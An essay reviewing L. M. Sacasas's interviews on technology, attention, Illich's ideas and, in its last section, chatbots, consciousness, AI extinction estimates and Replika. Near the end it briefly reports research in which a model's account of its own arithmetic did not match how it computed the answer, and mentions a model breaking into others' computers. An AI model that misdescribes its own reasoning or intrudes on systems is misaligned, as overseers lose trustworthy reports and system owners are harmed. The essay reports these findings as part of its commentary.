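# L. M. Sacasas's Podcast Appearances and Interviews on Technology and AI

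## Who Sacasas is, where he has been interviewed, and the ideas he brings

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is a writer and teacher in Gainesville, Florida, who writes about technology and how it affects its users. He launched his newsletter, *The Convivial Society*, on Substack in 2018, according to Lost Prophets, a podcast about mid-century thinkers and the people who carry on their work. Before that he kept a blog, *The Frailest Thing*, and in 2019 he published an essay collection of the same name. He works at the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, a non-denominational institution across the street from the University of Florida. He was the center's associate director in 2020 and its executive director by 2023. His writing grew out of his doctoral studies at the University of Central Florida. He explained in Hope in Source's *Ivan Illich* that he entered the programme around 2009 while holding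 a job, found no intellectual community in just attending classes, and began thinking aloud online instead. He completed everything but the dissertation and kept posting.

### The interviews

Sacasas has appeared most often on Hope in Source, Henry Zhu's podcast about what Eghbal and Zhu describe as the parallels between faith and open source software. Zhu talked with him in *The Convivial Society (Michael Sacasas)* (2020), *Natural Limits*, and *Attending to Silence (Michael Sacasas)* (2021). For *Ivan Illich*, Zhu turned the episode over to two scholars. Other Christian hosts have also interviewed Sacasas. Roberts (2020), in *Technology, Formation, Community, and Narrative in the Digital Age (Michael Sacasas)*, ranked him among the most thoughtful commentators on technology now writing. Ken Myers interviewed him about Illich for Mars Hill Audio (2021), and the editors of a Christian magazine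 talked with him about AI on their podcast, Plough (2023).

Two hosts at large news organisations have interviewed Sacasas for a general audience. Ezra Klein had read his list of 41 questions to ask of any technology, and invited him onto The Ezra Klein Show for the episode *41 Questions For The Technologies We Use, and That Use Us*. Sean Illing of Vox interviewed him for The Gray Area episode *The power of attention in a world of distraction* (2022).

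The remaining shows are more specialised. On Boundaryless, which covers platforms and organisations, Sacasas discussed examples of convivial tools, the need for limits, and the accuracy of Illich's predictions about mental health, education and work. In Other Life's *The Abolition of Institutions*, he and the philosopher Nina Power discussed Illich on technology, institutions and the senses. On Imperfect World, he and the host, Hobson, talked about judgement, the good life, and where traditions and cultures overlap or differ. The Gradient's *L.M. Sacasas* reached listeners interested in AI, and the theme of The Examined Life's *Michael Sacasas* was one of his own questions. *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence* is a written exchange with Sam for the newsletter Connective Tissue.

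Dates in the table are release dates unless marked "rec." for recording. A dash means that the show notes name no host.

| Date | Show | Host or interviewer | Audience | Subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jul 2020 | Roberts | Alastair Roberts | Christian | Formation, community, narrative | None known |
| 12 Oct 2020 | Hope in Source | Henry Zhu | Faith and software | Conviviality, schooling | Yes |
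| 12 Oct 2020 | Hope in Source | Henry Zhu | Faith and software | Limits, medicine, death | Yes |
| Dec 2020 (rec.) | Hope in Source | Madhu Suri Prakash, Dana Stuchul | Faith and software | Why read Illich | Yes |
| 3 Aug 2021 | The Ezra Klein Show | Ezra Klein | Current affairs | Questions to ask of a tool | Yes |
| 31 Aug 2021 | Hope in Source | Henry Zhu | Faith and software | Silence, attention | Yes |
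| 19 Nov 2021 | Mars Hill Audio | Ken Myers | Christian | Illich | None known |
| 20 Jan 2022 (rec.) | Boundaryless | – | Organisation design | Convivial organisations | Yes |
| By early 2022 | Other Life | – | Independent intellectuals | Illich on institutions | None known |
| 8 Dec 2022 | The Gray Area | Sean Illing | Current affairs | Attention | None known |
| 19 Apr 2023 | Plough | Peter Mommsen, Susannah Black Roberts | Christian | AI and human uniqueness | Yes |
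| 15 Aug 2024 | The Gradient | – | AI | Skills, inevitability, embodiment | None known |
| After Oct 2021 | Hope in Source | Henry Zhu | Faith and software | "Everyone is 'Protestant' Online" | None known |
| Undated | Hobson | Christopher Hobson | Ethics and society | The good life, judgement | None known |
| Undated | Lost Prophets | – | Readers of social critics | Illich, the Amish, embodiment | None known |
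| Undated | The Examined Life | – | General, philosophical | What to keep doing ourselves | None known |
| Undated | Sam | Sam | Community and civic life | Conviviality, inevitability | Written Q&A |

### Where the ideas come from

Sacasas gives the fullest account of his sources in the December 2020 interview with Prakash and Stuchul, both of Penn State University, who edit the *International Journal of Illich Studies*. Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was a Roman Catholic priest who gave up his official duties after a quarrel with the hierarchy in the late 1960s and went on to attack schools, hospitals and most of the other institutions modern people take pride in. Prakash had been Illich's friend and Stuchul had attended his lectures, and Sacasas admitted he felt sheepish explaining Illich to them.

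Sacasas said in Hope in Source that his basic question is how to live well, and in particular how tools affect the answer. He named three traditions of criticism behind his work. The first is media ecology, the study of how media shape perception and social life, which he draws from Marshall McLuhan, Walter Ong and Neil Postman. The second is the mid-century criticism of technological society by Illich, Lewis Mumford and the French thinker Jacques Ellul. The third is academic philosophy of technology, including the work of Carl Mitcham and Albert Borgmann. Illich also belongs partly to the first group, since Sacasas connects his late work on the history of reading to the media ecologists. Many of the same writers appear in his other interviews. The reading list Roberts had earlier posted with their conversation ran from Postman to Ellul, and on The Ezra Klein Show Sacasas recommended Illich,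 Borgmann and the political theorist Hannah Arendt. He makes no claim to originality and describes himself as channelling these writers. That description is modest but roughly accurate, so weaknesses in Illich's thought are usually weaknesses in his as well.

All three traditions lead him to deny the popular view that tools are inert things people put to good or bad use. Sacasas calls technology the material infrastructure of moral life, and he thinks it shapes that life through habit. He told Sam that he got this idea from Craig Gay, a sociologist he read during his theological education. Gay argued that people fail to live by the beliefs they profess because economic, political and technological structures train them before they start reasoning. Some religious traditions blame ignorance and prescribe more teaching, which on Gay's account is not enough on its own. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After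 Virtue* then gave Sacasas an ethics built around practices. On this view, a tool forms a person's desires as well as serving them.

In Hope in Source, he applies this approach to *Fortnite*. Parents who ask whether the game will harm their child usually mean measurable harm, such as aggression. Sacasas grants that researchers dispute any causal link between games and violence, and recalls playing a good deal of *Mortal Kombat* without feeling tempted to violence. He would rather ask what habits the game builds and what sort of person those habits produce over the years. He concedes that this method won't give parents a simple yes or no. His question is richer, but answering it still requires evidence about effects. Most people will agree that tools shape habits, but they disagree about which habits, in whom, and how strongly, and virtue ethics alone can't settle that.

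When Stuchul pressed him for something more personal, Sacasas turned to the end of *Deschooling Society*, where Illich uses the myth of Prometheus to frame a choice between a life of planning and control and a life that receives the world as a gift. He paired this with a line from the farmer and poet Wendell Berry about living the given life rather than the planned one. Ellul's name for the opposing attitude is technique, a whole way of approaching life through efficient method, of which machines are only one part. Someone with this attitude sees everything as raw material, and Sacasas thinks modern devices encourage this, particularly in a consumer economy where using things up seems to have no consequences.

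Parenting is his most concrete example. He borrows Alison Gopnik's contrast between the carpenter, who shapes a child to a design, and the gardener, who provides good conditions and accepts that watermelon seeds will not produce tomatoes. Gardeners also use tools, so the contrast is about the attitude of the person using them.

### Conviviality and the point where tools turn on their users

The newsletter's title is a homage to Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and a response to Ellul's *The Technological Society*. Sacasas explained to Sam that Illich used "conviviality" to mean learning to live well together, and he picked out three elements. The first is human scale, meaning speed, size and power that suit embodied creatures with limits. The second is freedom, meaning that people direct the tool to their own ends and do not come to depend on it. The third is hospitality, meaning welcoming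 someone and sharing a meal, which mattered more and more to Illich in later life. Illich used "tool" and "institution" interchangeably, so a school counts as a tool. A map and compass are convivial because using them trains the user, whereas using GPS does not. When asked at a conference to name an ideal technology, Sacasas chose the table.

Readers with libertarian leanings can find plenty to like in Illich's ideas about freedom, but Sacasas warned Zhu in Hope in Source that they would be taking only half of his argument. Illich wanted people to become capable so that they could rely on one another, and he objected that professional services teach people to depend on a product instead of a neighbour. The standard example is burial. Writing in Mexico in the 1970s, Illich observed that a generation earlier families and friends had buried their own dead, needing professionals only to dig the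 grave and bless the body, but that undertakers were now taking over the whole rite. Sacasas calls this kind of loss deskilling, by which he means losing part of living as a human being rather than losing a factory skill. The idea of the neighbour comes from the parable of the Good Samaritan, which Illich read as an answer to the question of who one's neighbour is. Sacasas adds that people can recognise a stranger as a neighbour only when they meet face to face.

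Not everyone has the money or time to act on Sacasas's ideas. In the pandemic interview he spoke warmly of families who had rediscovered teaching their own children, but acknowledged that a single mother without money or free time might not get that chance. Prakash pressed him on unequal access to schooling and unequal death rates. Sacasas agreed, and conceded that talk of "opportunity" can naively ignore damage that came long before. He then returned to deskilling, arguing that parents feel unable to teach because schools have taken over the job. That may be true, but it doesn't address the single mother's lack of time.

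Sacasas finds counterproductivity the most useful of Illich's ideas. It is the claim that a tool or institution begins to defeat its own purpose once it grows past a certain threshold. *Tools for Conviviality* opens with two thresholds in medicine. At the first, inexpensive knowledge brings large gains: people learn the importance of clean water, and doctors can treat basic infections. At the second, which Illich put around the middle of the twentieth century, medicine starts to cause illness. In Hope in Source, Sacasas gives the example of radiation from frequent X-rays before doctors understood the danger. Counterproductivity is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, in which each extra unit helps a little less. Past the second threshold, extra units do harm, and the institution responds by supplying more. Illich compared this response to American escalation in Vietnam. Credentials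 in schooling follow the same pattern. Once everyone has a high school diploma, employers want a degree, then a master's. Illich remarked that schools also tell people exactly where they dropped out, and Sacasas offered his own unfinished doctorate as an example.

Sacasas applies the idea to software, using Facebook as his example. When someone asked online whether the trouble with Facebook was its scale, he thought the answer was obviously yes. "The only thing Facebook can ever offer you is more Facebook," he told Prakash and Stuchul. In a newsletter passage that Zhu reproduced beside the *Natural Limits* transcript, he wrote that the company cannot contemplate one remedy, suspending operations, because nobody there questions the belief that connection is always good. By this reasoning, some answers to debates about moderation may be better than others, but none removes a problem that comes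 from connecting so many people so fast.

That is plausible about Facebook, but the general theory gives no way to tell when a threshold has been passed. Sacasas himself recounts that early modern readers complained, in very familiar terms, of too many books, and that people then developed habits of literacy to cope. He thinks the amount of information today may be past the point where new skills can help. He may be right, but a critic in 1600 could have said the same, and he offers no measurement that would distinguish the two cases. Medicine is also a problem for Illich's theory, because life expectancy in rich countries kept rising for decades after his second threshold. Sacasas calls this contested territory and stresses that Illich cared about the quality of the added years.

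### "Are you just anti-technology?"

Sacasas raised this charge himself, after Stuchul described a neighbour who saw the Tesla as the answer to climate change. He would not rule out that a new device might help, but he distrusts the habit of expecting the next technology to repair everything the last arrangement broke. He answered the charge by saying that Illich had no illusions about returning to a state of nature and was looking for tools appropriate to human flourishing. Sacasas's own use of technology fits this view. He moved to a newsletter because email is free of the rhythm of social media. It waits in the inbox, and readers can delete it or come back to it when they like. He told Zhu that a video call between two people works well enough, though he would prefer to talk across a table, and that fifty little screens would spoil it.

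The idea of thresholds also gives Sacasas a reply to people who ask, as they often do, whether critics would have opposed every earlier invention. Someone who believes in thresholds can welcome the earlier steps and still object to the next one. The logic is sound, but it depends entirely on locating the threshold. Sacasas is also careful about the word "limits", which he knows has been applied to the exclusion of women from public life. He told Zhu that saying limits are good leaves open which limits and who chooses them.

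Sacasas states only one disagreement with Illich, which is about family size. In a couple of passages, Illich seems to include large families among the things people should be ready to give up. Sacasas told Prakash and Stuchul that he might be misreading this, and that he did not think everyone ought to have many children. But he turned Illich's own language of gift against him, saying that a child is a gift and that a large family may be some people's calling. Prakash answered that Illich had been horrified by national one-child programmes. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because Sacasas had already set coercive population control aside.

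### How openly he speaks as a Christian

Stuchul asked Sacasas whether he was a Christian, and he said, "I am. Yes." He is seldom so plain about his faith, and how much he says depends on whom he is talking to. On Plough, discussing people who grow attached to chatbots, he said he was tempted "as a Christian" to see their attachment as a search for the acknowledgement they want from their Creator. After Susannah Black Roberts read aloud from Isaiah on idols, he went further, discussing Augustine's restless heart and what he called theological anthropology. With Sam, whose newsletter is not religious, he gave "metaphysical and religious commitments" as his reason for receiving the world with gratitude, and immediately added that Arendt, who was not religious, had also described the world as a "gift from nowhere".

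The two conversations were on different subjects, which limits the contrast between them, but the same belief seems to underlie both. Secular readers can approach Sacasas's view through Arendt, but they may not be able to accept all of it, because a gift from no one leaves nobody to thank. He also doesn't treat faith as protection against the attitudes he criticises. Talking with Zhu about the modern urge to prolong life whatever the sacrifice, he wondered whether it came from losing belief in anything after death, then remarked that one is as likely to meet it inside the churches as outside.

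## Attention and the questions to ask of a tool

The list of questions that led Ezra Klein to invite Sacasas onto his podcast began as a reply to the technology writer Om Malik. In November 2014 Malik complained that people in the industry did not understand the moral side of their work, and proposed adding a moral dimension to products. Sacasas replied three days later in a blog post, *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?*, that products already had a moral dimension and people only had to recognise it. His title adapts a question from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had asked whether artifacts have politics and concluded that they do.

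In the post, Sacasas uses a hammer to test his objection to the idea that tools are neutral. In the passage that P2P Foundation's *Criteria for Determining the Ethics of Artefacts* reprints, he grants that it matters whether someone uses a hammer to build a house or break a skull. But he also wants to know how holding a hammer changes what a person perceives, and what feelings it stirs up. His 41 questions grew out of that thought.

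Sacasas published the questions again in 2021, in The Convivial Society's *The Questions Concerning Technology*, after several stories about people who seemed bewildered that anyone could misuse a technology. Someone suggested that decent people find it hard to think like villains. Sacasas thought that trying to think like a villain might help but was too narrow, because ordinary, well-meant use has moral effects too. The list opens with "What sort of person will the use of this technology make of me?" Another question is "What will the use of this technology encourage me to ignore?" The fourteenth is "Does the use of this technology bring me joy?", which he says he wrote years before he had heard of Marie Kondo. He doesn't claim that the list is especially profound, though several developers told him they had printed it and put it up where they worked.

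On The Ezra Klein Show, Sacasas and Klein applied the questions to familiar products. In his introduction, Klein named a benefit and a drawback of each: Zoom tires people out but lets them cooperate across continents, and Google Maps weakens their sense of direction but keeps them from getting lost. Klein wanted to go beyond listing benefits and drawbacks and ask how tools change their users, and whether users even know what they want.

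Klein combined three of the questions, asking what a technology had required of other people, other creatures and the earth. Jason Kottke reprinted Sacasas's answer on his blog, in *41 Questions We Should Ask Ourselves About the Technology We Use*. Sacasas said that words like "cloud" make digital life sound weightless, when it runs on the energy grid and may begin in a mine where people extract rare earth metals in inhumane conditions and with great harm to the surrounding land. All of this is far from the shiny, clean-looking tablet on his living-room couch.

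That is a good use of the list, because a device's history isn't visible in the finished product. But making a bicycle also requires mining. Anyone who wants to act on the answer has to know how much metal the tablet contains, how bad the mine is and how many years the tablet will last, and they can't learn any of this through introspection.

### Why attention is a moral matter

Sacasas's December 2022 episode of The Gray Area was entirely about attention. He and Sean Illing spent 46 minutes discussing what attention is, what it is for and how modern technology threatens it. Sacasas drew on the French philosopher Simone Weil and the British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that learning to command one's attention has great moral significance. The episode's references include two essays by Murdoch, an essay and a letter by Weil, and Pascal's writing on diversion.

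Sacasas had explained his reasoning in The Convivial Society's *Attention, Austerity, Freedom* (2020). He values attention, like freedom, for what it connects a person to. Perfect attention to nothing would be worth very little, so complaints about distraction make sense only if something else deserved the attention, which he thinks is usually a person or the world nearby. He quotes Weil's remark that attention is "the rarest and purest form of generosity." When people lose the capacity for it, he cares less about whether they can still finish *War and Peace* than about whether they can look after themselves and their neighbours.

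In her essay on school studies, which is on Illing's list, Weil argues that a pupil who struggles honestly with a geometry problem and fails to solve it has still gained something, because the effort trains the capacity to attend. She thought both prayer and love of one's neighbour depended on that capacity. Murdoch took the word "attention" from Weil and illustrated it in "The Idea of Perfection" (1964) with a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him, to a girl who is common and tiresome. The mother behaves beautifully towards her daughter-in-law from the start. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see the girl as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch counts this as moral progress, even though the mother's outward conduct never changes. If Murdoch is right, a good deal of morality lies in how people look at one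 another before they choose anything, and a habit of glancing would do harm even if it never led to a bad act.

Sacasas admits to feeling the loss of focus and output himself, but he also worries about losing the world and the person he hopes to be. In *The moral force of attention and its psychic foundations*, Carrigan (2024) highlights a similar, later warning from Sacasas that people who lose the habit of patient attention are more likely to experience the world as a collection of inert things to use or consume.

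Two months before the Illing interview, Sacasas gave a reason to distrust productivity as the goal. In The Convivial Society's *The Pathologies of the Attention Economy* (2022), he drew on the theorists Yves Citton and Jonathan Crary to trace the worry about attention to the nineteenth century. Factory owners needed workers to concentrate on one repeated action all day, and manufacturers needed buyers to notice a flood of new goods. By 1910 researchers had run hundreds of laboratory studies on attention in advertising. Sacasas sees a pattern in which commercial and industrial interests build surroundings that break up attention, treat the resulting inattention as a defect in the person, and then devise techniques to correct it. His recent example is pandemic schooling, when schools sat young children at computers for hours and companies saw a market for software to monitor whether they were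 paying attention.

So he asks whose interests a person serves by training their attention. By this reasoning, someone who takes up meditation to get through more email may only be serving the arrangement that scattered their mind. Citton extends the argument to diagnoses of attention deficit disorder. Sacasas hesitates to agree with him fully, because listening to people's stories has taught him that no theory covers every case.

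Sacasas's evidence that digital media have damaged attention is weaker than his account of why such damage would matter. He cites a historical pattern and frankly describes his own failures of will, but neither can establish that people with smartphones pay attention less well than their grandparents did. His alarm about digital media depends on that comparison, although his moral claim does not.

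### Silence, and whether attention is a resource

Sacasas and Henry Zhu discussed attention through the subject of silence in Hope in Source's *Attending to Silence* (2021). Two people sitting together after a death can communicate love without saying anything. Sacasas thinks this kind of silence is impossible on social media because it requires people to be physically together. Online, people either fail to notice a silence or treat it as suspicious. He remembered opening Twitter after a school shooting in Connecticut, feeling that he had to post something, and realising that he had nothing to say. He wondered, a bit sardonically, whether he could post a blank space. He also sees a tactical use for silence. Criticising a provocateur spreads the provocateur's message, so it may be wiser to say nothing and stop the message from spreading through one's own small part of the network.

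Illich had called silence a commons, something people share by custom and nobody owns or manages. He liked to tell how, as a baby in the 1920s, he travelled to his grandfather's island off the Dalmatian coast on the boat that carried the island's first loudspeaker. As Sacasas reads the story, everyone on the island had until then had roughly the same chance of being heard, and the loudspeaker amplified one voice over the rest. Zhu objected that people could pass the microphone around or buy their own. Sacasas replied that this starts an arms race that ends with nobody able to be heard, even though everyone can speak. He conceded that people had other ways of silencing each other before loudspeakers. This is a large concession, because the old silence was not a commons for people the village ignored, some of whom may have found listeners for the first time online.

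Sacasas makes a parallel argument about attention in his essay "Your Attention Is Not a Resource", which Ever Not Quite's *If Your Attention Isn’t a Resource, What Is It?* (2026) discusses at length. He is challenging an idea from Herbert Simon, who observed around 1970 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. Sacasas answers that if attention is scarce, a competitive market for it is inevitable, and that anyone who thinks of it as a resource has already invited somebody to extract it. He therefore rejects the idea that attention is a scarce resource, arguing that people have "exactly as much attention" as they need at any given moment, provided they also know what it would be good for them to do. In his view, they lack judgement about where to direct it.

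Sacasas told Zhu that he thinks of attention as trained bodily perception, whereas people tend to imagine it as hard thinking, almost with the eyes shut. Painters, scientists and baseball players all have to learn to see. He described an art historian who makes students sit in front of one painting for three hours before writing about it, and whose students report noticing some things only after the first hour. Unlike a stock of oil, this kind of skill grows with use. Zhu gave an example of how using a tool had trained his attention. Once he started riding New York's shared bicycles, he began to notice docking stations he had previously ignored, and his sense of where he could go in the city changed.

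One reader of Ever Not Quite accepted the practical advice but not the claim that people have exactly enough attention. Waking hours are limited, and even in an ideal world there might be more things worth attending to than time to attend to them. The reader argued that the claim assumes a benevolent order that fits human capacities to human duties. Sacasas may well believe in such an order, but readers who don't share his faith have no reason to. A woman with a newborn and a dying father knows what it would be good for her to do and cannot do all of it. The critic Alan Jacobs seems closer to the truth in The New Atlantis' *Attending to Technology*, where he takes the more moderate view that attention is a partially renewable resource if people look after it.

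Sacasas's own account of the history is also a reason not to give the word "resource" much importance. Advertisers were measuring attention decades before Simon described it as scarce, so the trade in attention probably produced the metaphor and would continue without it.

His remedy is *askesis*, the Greek word behind "asceticism", which he translates as training. Illich believed that Western universities had trained the mind separately from the desires and the body since about the twelfth century. Sacasas applies this to misinformation. Fact-checking courses assume that students want to know the truth and can bear to find their own side in the wrong. Without those virtues, he told Zhu, the skills may only make people better at defending their errors. He accepts that warning labels and bans have a place, but expects them to make matters worse because the people affected feel targeted. His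 point about virtue is persuasive, but he gave no evidence for his empirical prediction about labels.

### Four questions for an AI writing assistant

The following example is mine, not Sacasas's. A woman answers customer complaints for a furniture shop in English, her second language. Her email program now has an AI assistant that drafts replies, and she wonders whether to use it.

Another question to ask of a tool is "How does this technology empower me? At whose expense?" It empowers her because customers stop judging her by her grammar and she gets home on time. The expense is harder to identify, but it may fall on a colleague whom everybody used to ask to check their letters.

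"What practices will the use of this technology displace?" It will displace writing in English, which was how she was improving her English. It may also displace reading each complaint closely enough to answer it.

Another question is what the world would be like if everyone used the technology "exactly as I use it". Customers would have assistants write their complaints too, and the shop would exchange long, fluent letters with people who had not written them. Sacasas likes the philosopher Evan Selinger's line "Effort is the currency of care", which applies here because apologies that took no effort to write would soon be worth almost nothing.

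Sacasas asks, "Can I be held responsible for the actions which this technology empowers?" She can, because if a draft promises a refund that the shop does not owe, she will have to explain it to her manager. He then asks whether she would feel better if nobody could hold her responsible. On a bad afternoon the answer might be yes, and she would learn something about why she likes the assistant.

The exercise turns up things that a comparison of minutes saved and mistakes made would miss. It also yields a sensible rule, to read every draft before sending it. But the first answer favours the assistant and the second counts against it, and the list gives no way to decide whether getting home on time outweighs better English in two years. The third answer is discouraging and mostly beyond her control. She may not have a choice anyway, if her manager sets the daily quota assuming that everybody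 uses the assistant.

### The rush to the answer

Sacasas told Sam that people always ask him the practical question, that he sympathises with it, and that he has accepted that the answers may not be his to imagine. He dwells on questions because he thinks "this rush to the answer" is part of the problem, and he wants to slow down his own thinking as well as other people's. He sees the rush as another effect of technique, in which the world becomes a set of problems for engineers to fix.

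This is a fair reply to someone who wants a verdict before looking, but the woman in the furniture shop has already looked and still has to answer a complaint by five o'clock. The reply also treats a request for guidance as a symptom of the problem, which makes it very hard for any critic to be heard.

Sacasas gave Zhu a better defence of his list while talking about something else. A reading group he led on Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* had been discussing a law that becomes unjust when officials apply it to the letter. One member said the law just needed another exception. Sacasas doubted that anyone could write enough exceptions to do without human judgement, and he thought the attempt was destructive. The same reasoning applies to his list, because a formula that scored the 41 answers and added them up would be the kind of automated decision he objects to. The missing weights therefore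 follow from his view and are not an oversight, and one person deciding about one tool can probably manage without them.

Sacasas's list is less help in deciding who should act. Its 41 questions are written in the first person singular, and none contains the word "we". Mills, in *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology*, also leaves readers to weigh the answers, but asks whether people can take communal responsibility for a technology's effects and whether an ordinary person can repair it. Transforming Teachers' *Questions concerning technology*, written for Christian educators, recommends Sacasas's list to both creators and consumers of technology, two groups that can do very different things with the answers.

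Sacasas addresses this outside the list, in his 2020 essay, where he compares resisting a harmful technology to wearing a mask in the pandemic. One mask will not end a pandemic, but people should still wear one, for the sake of others as much as themselves. A household might suffer no harm from its Ring doorbell camera, but widespread use of the cameras can hurt marginalised neighbours and reduce trust on the street. He supports regulation and collective action but refuses to wait for them.

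Sacasas told Sam that people need communities in which to make these choices. He pointed to the Amish, who treat a new tool like a new species in an ecosystem, because it may change everything around it, and decide together whether to accept it. They can do so because they live in small groups with a shared purpose and some authority over their members. Most people, as Sacasas admits, have none of that and must try to build such communities while already making the choices. Without such a community, a developer can answer all 41 questions carefully and still have no power to hold back the product.

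## Chatbots, consciousness and loneliness

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sacasas spoke with Peter Mommsen and Susannah Black Roberts, the hosts of Plough's podcast, about people who build AI despite believing it may end in catastrophe. The hosts also asked whether chatbots were conscious and how they would affect lonely people. Sacasas said he had trouble telling hype from reality, partly because of the term "AI", which he thought companies attached to products much as they had once used "electric", "atomic" and "cloud". He also noticed that people ask what chatbots are, whereas they usually ask what a new technology can do.

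### Prediction and understanding

As Mommsen was listing possible questions, Sacasas interrupted to answer whether the machines were conscious: "The answer's no." He had already distinguished being conscious from presenting as conscious, and had wondered whether the difference would matter in practice if people took the presentation at face value.

Black Roberts raised most of the philosophical points. She objected to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people talking to it cannot tell it from a human. She also suggested that programmers find conscious machines plausible because they already picture a person as a program running on meat. She pointed to a much older debate about whether the intellect is immaterial. Sacasas agreed that many people writing about AI did not know that debate, but he did not argue for an immaterial intellect himself and instead based his argument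 on how the models work.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from an immense amount of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Developers then adjust it using human feedback, a step Sacasas also mentioned. He called the result an elaborate prediction machine and said that nothing like understanding occurs at any point. He said people have thrown "a mathematical web around language" and can now manipulate it as they have long manipulated nature. Black Roberts went further, saying such a model understands no more than the predictive text on a phone.

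His description of the training was fair in early 2023 but is now out of date. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, whether or not a person would have written those words. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

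In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal activity of a Claude model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal representation of "rabbit" was already active, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model was writing towards a particular ending even though it produced one word at a time.

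So "prediction" describes a model's output but not how the model produces it. Predicting the next line of a new proof may require following the proof. Sacasas could reply that he means something richer by understanding, since he told the hosts that a robust idea of intelligence might include self-awareness and the ability to combine memory, bodily experience and reason. A chatbot may well fall short of that standard no matter what it can prove, but the reason would then be his definition, and the point about prediction would add nothing to his argument.

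His "no" on consciousness is easier to defend than the reason he gave for it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, assessed AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. It concluded that no current system was conscious, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that would meet the theories' criteria. Lindsey's team also found a reason to distrust models' descriptions of themselves. Their model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. If a model's account of its arithmetic comes from human writing, its account of its feelings may too.

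Sacasas's warning about metaphor holds whether or not chatbots are conscious. People named computer memory after a human ability, then began to think of human memory as storage. He thinks remembering is a much more complicated, bodily and moral activity than that, and that people are starting to misunderstand "intelligence" in the same way. He compared the problem to Thomas Aquinas's view of language about God. Believers attribute emotions to God but also hold that God does not undergo emotions as people do, so the words are true only by analogy, which people easily forget. The same caution applies to the sceptics' term "predictive text", which is also an analogy, and a phone keyboard is a poor guide to a system that solves Olympiad problems.

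### Fear as publicity

Mommsen brought up the risk of extinction, citing estimates gathered by the blogger Scott Alexander that ranged from 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Sacasas remembered a column by Ezra Klein that gave a median estimate of about 10 percent for the chance of some grave harm, though he was unsure of the wording. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Sacasas then repeated the question Klein puts to people in the industry: if they take that number seriously, why don't they stop?

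He suspected that money was part of the answer. A company gains attention when people believe it has made something fearsome, and critics who accept its claims at face value help advertise the product. But he granted that some of those involved believe what they say. Klein had reported that they felt a responsibility to shepherd a new intelligence into the world, and Sacasas heard something religious in this. He cited the historian David Noble, whose book *The Religion of Technology* has a chapter on the quasi-religious hopes of early AI researchers. He also recalled Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the pull of a technically sweet problem. Oppenheimer made the remark at his 1954 security hearing, though Sacasas remembered him making it before Congress.

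His example of the publicity motive was GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. He said the company announced that the model was too powerful to release, then released it a few weeks later. The full model actually came out almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published that February, that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to impersonate others or produce fake news, spam and abusive posts. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

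The worry had some basis. According to OpenAI's August update, researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. By then the company had also spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, so holding it back was achieving less and less. Still, others shared Sacasas's suspicion. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, and that OpenAI had adopted its gradual release plan only in May.

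The corrected story is still consistent with some showmanship, but it is a weak precedent for claims about extinction because OpenAI had warned about deceptive and abusive text. A motive for giving a warning also doesn't make the warning false. The people who answered the AI Impacts survey had published at large machine-learning conferences, and many of them had no product to sell. Publicity is also a more plausible explanation for warnings that make the product look impressive. A company that reports its own model breaking into somebody else's computers risks lawsuits and regulation, and it would be strange to do that for attention. Noble's history is limited in a similar way, since religious hopes may explain why people build a machine but not whether the machine is dangerous.

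### Replika and the listener who does not judge

Sacasas spent more of the conversation on what he called a non-apocalyptic danger. He had written about Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka. Its users can set up a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner, and some suffered badly when they lost the app's erotic features. On the podcast he tentatively connected the loss with a court case in Italy about children's privacy.

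*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an emergency order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, required Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante had found that Replika asked new users for a name, email address and gender but did not check their age or block those who said they were minors. It was also concerned about emotionally fragile adults. Luka responded by blocking access from Italy.

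The order did not cover users outside Italy, so Luka decided what happened to erotic chat in other countries. By the end of March the company had limited sexual conversations to people who had been active on 1 February, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante suspended its order in June 2023, on conditions that included age checks. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine, which Luka appealed.

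Sacasas traced such attachments to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It did little more than reflect users' statements back to them, as a therapist might, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The tendency to treat a conversational program as a person became known as the ELIZA effect. Sacasas thinks people can find solace in a chatbot even if they would admit, when pressed, that it is a machine.

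That may be so, but it matters whether people believe they are talking to a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people took part in written exchanges meant to build friendship quickly. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. Replika users know they are talking to an AI, and may get less from it than someone misled into thinking it was human.

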